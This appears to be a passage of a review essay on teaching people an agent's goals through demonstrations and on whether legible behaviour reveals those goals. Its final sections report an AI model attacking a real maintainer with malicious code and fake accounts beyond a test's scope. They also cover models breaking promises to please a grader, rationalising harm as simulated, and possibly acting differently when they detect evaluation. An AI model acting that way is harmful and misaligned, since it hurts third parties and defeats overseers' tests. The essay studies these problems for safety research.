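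Suppose a person considers three rewards equally likely. One is the true reward, another puts more weight on keeping away from other cars, and the third puts more weight on avoiding turns. The table shows how far the car's path is from the best path for each wrong reward, and the person's resulting belief in the true one:

| Situation | Distance from "keep away" path | Distance from "avoid turns" path | Exact learner | All-or-nothing, τ = 2 m | Gradual, λ = 0.1 |
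|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 m | 0 m | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Merging near another car | 20 m | 1 m | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| Slow car ahead | 1 m | 15 m | 100% | 50% | 47% |
| Both of the last two | – | – | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Either situation with traffic is enough for the exact learner, because that learner notices even a 1-metre difference. A learner who overlooks differences of up to 2 metres needs to see both situations.

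Huang and colleagues assumed that people need several examples, so they chose the values of τ and λ that made the program show the largest number of different ones. They did not estimate these values from human data. The program adds one example at a time, always the one that most raises the learner's belief in the true weights, and stops after ten examples or when no example would raise that belief further.

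### The driving study

The researchers simulated 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In most of them, the two cars had no need to interact. The others were of three types, and in each the car could follow either of two strategies:

- When merging, it could go ahead of the other car or behind it.
- With a slow car in front, it could stay behind or pass.
- With a car close behind, it could change lanes or speed up.

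The first tests used simulated learners. Random examples taught the exact learner perfectly but were of little use to the inexact ones. Examples chosen with the position measure worked fairly well even for learners that used a different measure.

Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people online and kept the data from the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals. Each person watched examples chosen for the exact learner or for one of the five inexact ones. After that, they saw six new situations and picked which of four paths the car would take in each. Each answer was scored as the person's confidence from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

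People learned best from examples chosen with the model that combined the position measure and the all-or-nothing update. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the example chosen for an exact learner (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked this model for the comparison because it had done best of the five, which makes a chance difference more likely to look real. Examples chosen with most of the other models taught people little better than the example for an exact learner. Neither the type of update nor the distance measure had a significant effect overall, though the effect of the distance measure was close to significant (p = 0.07).

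A harder test compared chosen examples with random ones. Another 33 people watched the car in eight random situations, and the researchers kept the data from 28 of them. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers had generated 1,000 random sequences and used one of middling informativeness. People scored higher with the best model's examples than with the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for an exact learner appeared to do worse than random examples. The number of examples in each condition had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03), so this was not simply because they saw only one example.

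### Showing both sides of a choice

People generally did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead, but never behind, tended to expect it to merge ahead every time. A learner who inferred the reward weights would not assume this, because the same weights can lead a car to merge ahead in one situation and behind in another.

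Huang and colleagues therefore counted "helpful" examples. If a person saw three merges ahead and none behind, the count was 3 for a test of merging ahead and −3 for a test of merging behind. The count correlated with people's average scores at 0.83. They devised the count after seeing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation probably overstates how well it would predict new results.

The researchers then changed the program so that its examples cover every strategy. Once further examples would barely raise the learner's belief in the true weights, the program adds the most informative example of each missing strategy. They ran a new experiment with 63 people and kept the data from 53. One group saw examples chosen this way, and the other saw one random example of each strategy.

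The group taught by the improved program had the highest scores, and scored significantly higher than the earlier group that saw random situations (p = 0.049). The group that saw random examples with full coverage did not score significantly higher than that earlier group (p = 0.159). The paper takes this as evidence that both the model of the learner and the coverage are useful. But it reports no direct test between the two groups with full coverage, so it does not establish that the model added anything. The overall effect of coverage is also uncertain, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.07, but its F statistic of 1.82 corresponds to about 0.18.

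Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple tests. The p-value of 0.049 would no longer be significant after correcting for even two tests. The study is therefore better evidence that people misread one-sided examples than that the program teaches better than ordinary experience.

One possible reason for the misreading is that people copy behaviour directly, without inferring a reward. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people imitate in some contexts and infer a reward in others. In simulations, examples chosen for one kind of learner worked less well for the other. An experiment with people showed that matching the examples to how they were learning could improve their performance.

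### Graded steps and simpler scenes

The demonstrations that are most informative to an ideal learner may be too hard for people to interpret. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested this in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with three grid worlds, including one where a delivery robot must decide whether to go around mud. They replaced the mud and other objects with plain shapes so that people could not rely on prior knowledge. They measured how informative a demonstration was by how few reward functions it left possible.

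In their first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations per task and then had to find the robot's best path in new situations. Set Cover Optimal Teaching selected the most informative demonstrations for some people, while others saw less informative ones. People found the best path 67 percent of the time after demonstrations with little information, 65 percent after a medium amount and 61 percent after the maximum. These differences were not significant. People also rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

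In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. Some saw them ordered from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some saw only highly informative demonstrations. The choice of demonstrations and their order made no difference overall (p = 0.98). On the hardest tests, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46 percent correct, compared with 34 percent for those who went from easy to hard.

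The appearance of the scenes also affected scores on the hardest tests. People got 45 percent of these right when the scenes were uncluttered and each looked much like the one before, which made the important change stand out. With cluttered scenes that varied more, they got 31 percent right. Scores on easier tests did not differ significantly.

The same measure of information predicted which tests people would find difficult. People found the correct path 89 percent of the time when many different rewards would lead to it, but only 36 percent of the time when few would. A person with only a rough idea of the reward can still pass the easier kind of test, so a high average score may hide a poor understanding of the robot's finer trade-offs.

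### The path a person expects

The graded lessons may have failed because the researchers measured how informative the robot's path was by comparing it with alternatives that people would not think of. The usual calculation compares the robot's path with paths that change one action and then continue optimally. Some of these make little sense, such as a path that goes out of its way to avoid one patch of mud and then drives through another. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) instead compares the robot's path with paths a person might expect.

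Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 points for driving through mud. In the first demonstration, it takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, so a person can infer that the mud penalty is at least 2. In the next situation, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions. Someone who knows only that mud is bad may expect the robot to go around again. When it drives through, they learn that the penalty is at most 4.

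To find such demonstrations, the program samples rewards that the person might still believe and calculates the best path for each. It then shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining rewards.

The researchers recruited 216 people, excluded four with very low scores, and taught everyone three tasks. Both methods used the same number of demonstrations, which in theory provided the same total information:

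| Correct answers | Usual comparison | Comparison with expected paths |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 90% | 83% |
| Hard tests | 37% | 44% |

Both differences were significant, but they largely cancelled out, leaving no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). People taught with the new method also reported more mental effort and rewatched the demonstrations more often. Lee and colleagues suggest the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising. They also tried introducing the features of the reward gradually, for example by teaching the penalty for mud before the value of a recharging station, but this had no significant effect.

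### Testing people during the lesson

A teacher can find out whether a demonstration was too surprising by testing the person afterwards. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, built a program that runs such tests and keeps a weighted sample of reward functions the person might believe. After a demonstration, the program lowers the weight of reward functions that conflict with it, with larger reductions for greater conflicts. If the person gives a wrong answer on a test, the program shifts weight towards reward functions that would explain the answer. It uses the updated sample to choose what to show or test next.

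The study recruited 206 people and analysed 204, with 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one in which the robot had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching. The researchers matched the median number of demonstrations and tests across the groups. They measured the regret the robot would have had if it had followed the paths people predicted:

| Teaching method | Average regret |
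|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43 percent compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People in the three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so those ratings could not be used to identify who could predict it better.

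This is stronger evidence than in the earlier studies, because the improvement appeared in the overall result. But people taught with the full method also got more practice at predicting paths, the skill the final test measured. No group had the same practice without the program's model of their beliefs, so the study cannot show how much that model helped.

### Learning from the robot's mistakes

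School pupils sometimes remember mathematics better after explaining and correcting wrong answers. Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, applied this method to teaching people robot policies. Narayan based the lessons on Lee and colleagues' lessons with tests and corrections, and showed every participant the same demonstrations.

One group predicted the robot's path in each test, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the right path. Narayan chose the wrong paths from common mistakes in the earlier study, such as driving through mud as if its penalty were smaller than the penalty for two actions.

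Thirty-nine people took the lessons and an immediate test, and 30 of them returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, or in how much their results changed between the two. Narayan still writes in the thesis's abstract that the findings suggest better retention. The average number of correct answers rose between the tests in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the third. But only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, so these changes could easily be due to chance. Narayan estimates that a future study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

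Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly wrote about rewards and costs, while two mostly referred to copying earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did best. This gives some support for modelling people as learners who infer rewards. It does not show that teaching people to reason this way would help, because people chose their own style of reasoning, and those who were better at the task may have been more likely to think about rewards.

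### Summarising a policy and its changes

Researchers call the selection of a few revealing moments from an agent's behaviour policy summarisation. Some methods look for states where the best action is worth much more than the worst, without considering what the person already believes. A workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*, includes an alternative by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein. They treat the choice of demonstrations as an MDP whose reward depends on the person's current beliefs:

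score(s, a) = P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R) over rewards R that the person might believe

Suppose the agent goes left 88 percent of the time under its true reward, R\*. Showing the person this action scores 1.76 if they expect it 50 percent of the time, but only 1 if they already expect it 88 percent of the time. The program therefore concentrates on states where the agent's usual action would surprise the person.

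The score can also favour the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent goes left 88 percent of the time, but the person expects it to do so 97 percent of the time. Showing it go left scores 88/97, or 0.91, while showing it go right scores 12/3, or 4. A program that maximised this score would show the agent going right, although the agent rarely does. Huang and colleagues' program avoids this problem by always showing the best path. Choudhury and colleagues report that their method reduced policy loss compared with baseline methods, but they give no figures. They tested it on a simulated learner and leave studies with people to future work.

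People may also need to know whether retraining has made an agent better or worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people and analysed data from 280 of them. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, a program picked a new policy that fitted their corrections but could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants then watched the two policies side by side and chose which to keep.

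One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given corrections. The other group saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, the second group chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the first. The first group more often recognised improvements on the board they had corrected, doing so 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the second. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

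The reported statistics show that the analysis counted each choice separately, although one person could make up to five. This probably makes the p-values too small, but the difference in recognising harmful updates was large. A bigger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that the program found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the reward participants had been told to pursue. If nobody can write that reward down, the program must use an estimate, and an error in the estimate could hide the change people need to see.

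## Whether readable behaviour reveals an agent's real goals

People often supervise a robot by watching it and stepping in when it is about to make a mistake. If its motion shows early where it is heading, they should be able to tell sooner whether to step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), with 60 people and a real robot arm that had to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour.

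Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. A competent robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of the trials, and an incompetent one in 25 percent. The motion was predictable, legible or designed to hide the goal, which made six conditions with ten people in each. The robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that its successes would earn them more money.

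Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when to correct the robot. The robot's competence did make a difference, but in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted:

| Average | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people let pass | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Seconds before the first correction, legible motion | 13.6 | 14.8 |
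| Seconds before the first correction, predictable motion | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust a competent robot and therefore step in late, but now suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The study had ten people per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. The timing analysis also treated each person's many corrections as independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

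These errors matter if the robot learns from its supervisor, because some learning programs treat the absence of a correction as approval. The paper reports that failures made up 7.1 percent of the competent robot's uncorrected trials and 4.1 percent of the incompetent one's, but this does not fit its other figures. The competent robot planned to fail in 16 of its 64 trials and the incompetent one in 48, so the rates in the table imply about 1 percent and 26 percent. If the table is right, such a program would be wrong in about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected trials.

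### Lights, speech and gestures

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares coloured lights on a wheeled robot's base with a small humanoid robot that rides on top and can speak, turn its head and point. Both are used to signal that the wheeled robot is working normally, requesting attention, about to turn, experiencing an error or unable to get past an obstacle.

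The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and recruited 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich, who saw the robot in person. Both groups chose the meaning of each signal from a list. The average score was 65 percent correct online and 35 percent in the museum. The robot's physical presence may not explain the whole difference, because the museum visitors were different people and watched in groups of 5 to 30.

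Speech and gestures worked better than lights for three of the messages. The figures combine both settings:

| Message | Understood from speech and gestures | Understood from lights |
|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |

When an obstacle blocked the robot, 77 percent of people recognised a problem from a red light, compared with 54 percent when the humanoid asked them to clear the way and 28 percent when it only gestured. This odd result may be due to the list of answers, which had no option for a blocked path. Someone who understood the request could reasonably have answered that the robot wanted attention.

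Both studies asked people about a robot's next move. The supervisors of the robot arm also knew the right hole for each shape, so they only had to check whether the arm was heading for it. Working out an agent's general goals requires a much larger inference.

### From readable behaviour to known goals

The argument that readable behaviour makes an agent's goals known needs five premises:

1. The agent pursues some stable reward.
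2. That reward is among those the observer considers.
3. The observer draws inferences as the observer model predicts.
4. The agent acts the same when nobody is watching.
5. The agent is not trying to mislead the observer.

If all five hold, an observer who sees enough informative behaviour will identify the true reward, or at least the set of rewards that would produce the same behaviour.

### Whether the agent has a stable reward

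A robot that plans its own motion pursues one goal, because a designer wrote the cost function and the program minimises it. People do roughly the same over short periods, although they may occasionally change their goal, as Baker and colleagues' model allows.

The premise is less certain for language models that work as agents, running programs and using websites over many steps. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, but it doesn't write a reward function into the model. As a result, the model may have one tendency when it answers questions and another when it works on a long task.

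An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a way to look for a split between an agent's readable behaviour and its real goals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

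Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. They started from the model's summary of its work so far and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue from the same summary or asked it about the attack.

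With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their actions.

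Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In that case, no single simple reward describes the model in both situations. The results also fit a model that has a stable drive to finish its task and can correctly describe a harm but cause it anyway. Under either explanation, someone who inferred the model's goals from its answers would have predicted the wrong action.

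### Whether the observer considers the true reward

When a robot reaches for one of two objects on a table, an observer can see most of the plausible goals. The observer can also consider that the robot may have some other goal, as people seem to do when a dot's strongly exaggerated path makes them suspect that it is heading for neither goal.

The list of possible goals is harder to write for an agent that learned its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent's first step would be to the right 88 percent of the time under either goal. An observer who starts out considering both goals equally likely will still consider them equally likely after a thousand levels,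 but one who has never thought of "run right" will become almost certain that the agent wants the coin.

Now suppose the coin is on the left and the agent steps right. That step has a probability of 88 percent if the agent just runs right and 12 percent if it wants the coin, so the open-minded observer becomes 88 percent sure that the agent just runs right. The other observer can only conclude that the agent made a mistake.

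Language models present the same ambiguity. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two goals by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, according to which the grader preferred one coding style, A, and users preferred another, B. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

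gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. The documents had to describe the grader and users as being in conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models acted as if the other parties agreed with that one.

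To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trying to please. But on three of the four tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader before that training.

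They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task done at any cost and the other wanting honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

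| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task about doubled the odds of breaking the promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In tests of coding style, the preference for the grader over other parties also grew during training, while preferences among the other parties changed much less.

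The method can be compared to choosing an informative environment, like moving the coin to the left, although Højmark and colleagues present it as a way of measuring what causes a model's behaviour. Both create a situation in which two possible goals call for different actions. But moving a coin leaves the agent unchanged, while further training could alter more than the model's beliefs about the grader. At the early stage, for example, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, and the researchers suspect this was because it had read so much about honesty.

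The test also compares only the parties the researchers included. A model with some other goal might have a gap near zero, or might side with the grader because doing so happened to serve that goal. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders when writing code but, in ordinary conversation, rely on what usually satisfies users.

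### Whether the observer infers as expected

Experiments such as Baker and colleagues' mazes and Dragan and Srinivasa's videos of reaching support this premise, because people's guesses in them changed roughly as a noisy-rational observer's would.

Wang and colleagues generated their robot's paths with Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, but found no significant improvement in people's corrections. People may still have recognised the goal sooner, because a correction also depends on how much error a supervisor will tolerate. Suppose two people are both 80 percent sure that the arm is heading for the wrong hole. If one steps in at 70 percent and the other waits for 90, only the first will correct it. A program that estimates people's beliefs from their corrections would wrongly produce different estimates for these two.

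The drop in Schreiter and colleagues' museum scores is a reason for caution about the many legibility experiments that used online videos. The museum study tested lights, speech and gestures, so the drop could be smaller or larger for motion. Teaching people a reward function has similar problems, because people who see one-sided examples tend to expect the same strategy everywhere. A designer can measure how people respond and revise the observer model, so these findings weaken the premise less than they may seem to.

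### Whether the agent acts the same when unwatched

A simple planning program has no representation of an audience, so it behaves the same with or without one. But an agent that behaves legibly does so for an observer. In Kebüde and colleagues' study, people reached for a bottle more slowly when someone needed to read their movement. Such changes are harmless as long as they affect only how the agent pursues its goal. If being watched changes which goal it pursues, the observer can no longer assume that its behaviour reveals its real goal.

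Observers can't check whether readable behaviour reveals an agent's real goals just by watching more of it. Suppose a dangerous agent never attacks when it recognises a test, but attacks 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. An observer starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be this dangerous one or a safe one that never attacks, and then sees one test without an attack. If the dangerous agent would recognise only 2 percent of tests, the probability that the agent is safe rises from 50 to 71 percent. If it would recognise 90 percent, the probability rises to only 52 percent.

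Järviniemi and colleagues met this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
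| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. AISI had reported a similar doubt in April 2026. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research in its tests, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently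 because they knew they were being evaluated.

A model's suspicions can also make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the target was real. The absence of an attack is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might try if this were easier.

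### Whether the agent is trying to mislead

In a cooperative game where the human and robot share a reward, neither gains by misleading the other. An agent that acts as if it had another goal may also lose reward by doing so. But the first argument assumes that the agent shares the human's reward, which is what its behaviour is supposed to show. Dragan's thesis notes that the mathematics used to make a true goal clear can also be used to suggest a false one.

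Højmark and colleagues give examples of language models whose choices would mislead an observer in this way. When a prompt stated that a grader's preference conflicted with that of users, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. An observer who saw only the choice would have taken it as evidence that the model puts users first. This is one reason the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. Because the examples were selected, they do not show how common such reasoning is. Even with beliefs changed through training, the test can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

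An agent can also mislead observers without meaning to. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers often contained bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of them, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, all of which supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to the training details.

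Such reasoning is easy to read but misleading about what the model is doing. In a separate incident with an Anthropic model, the company's monitoring program would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.
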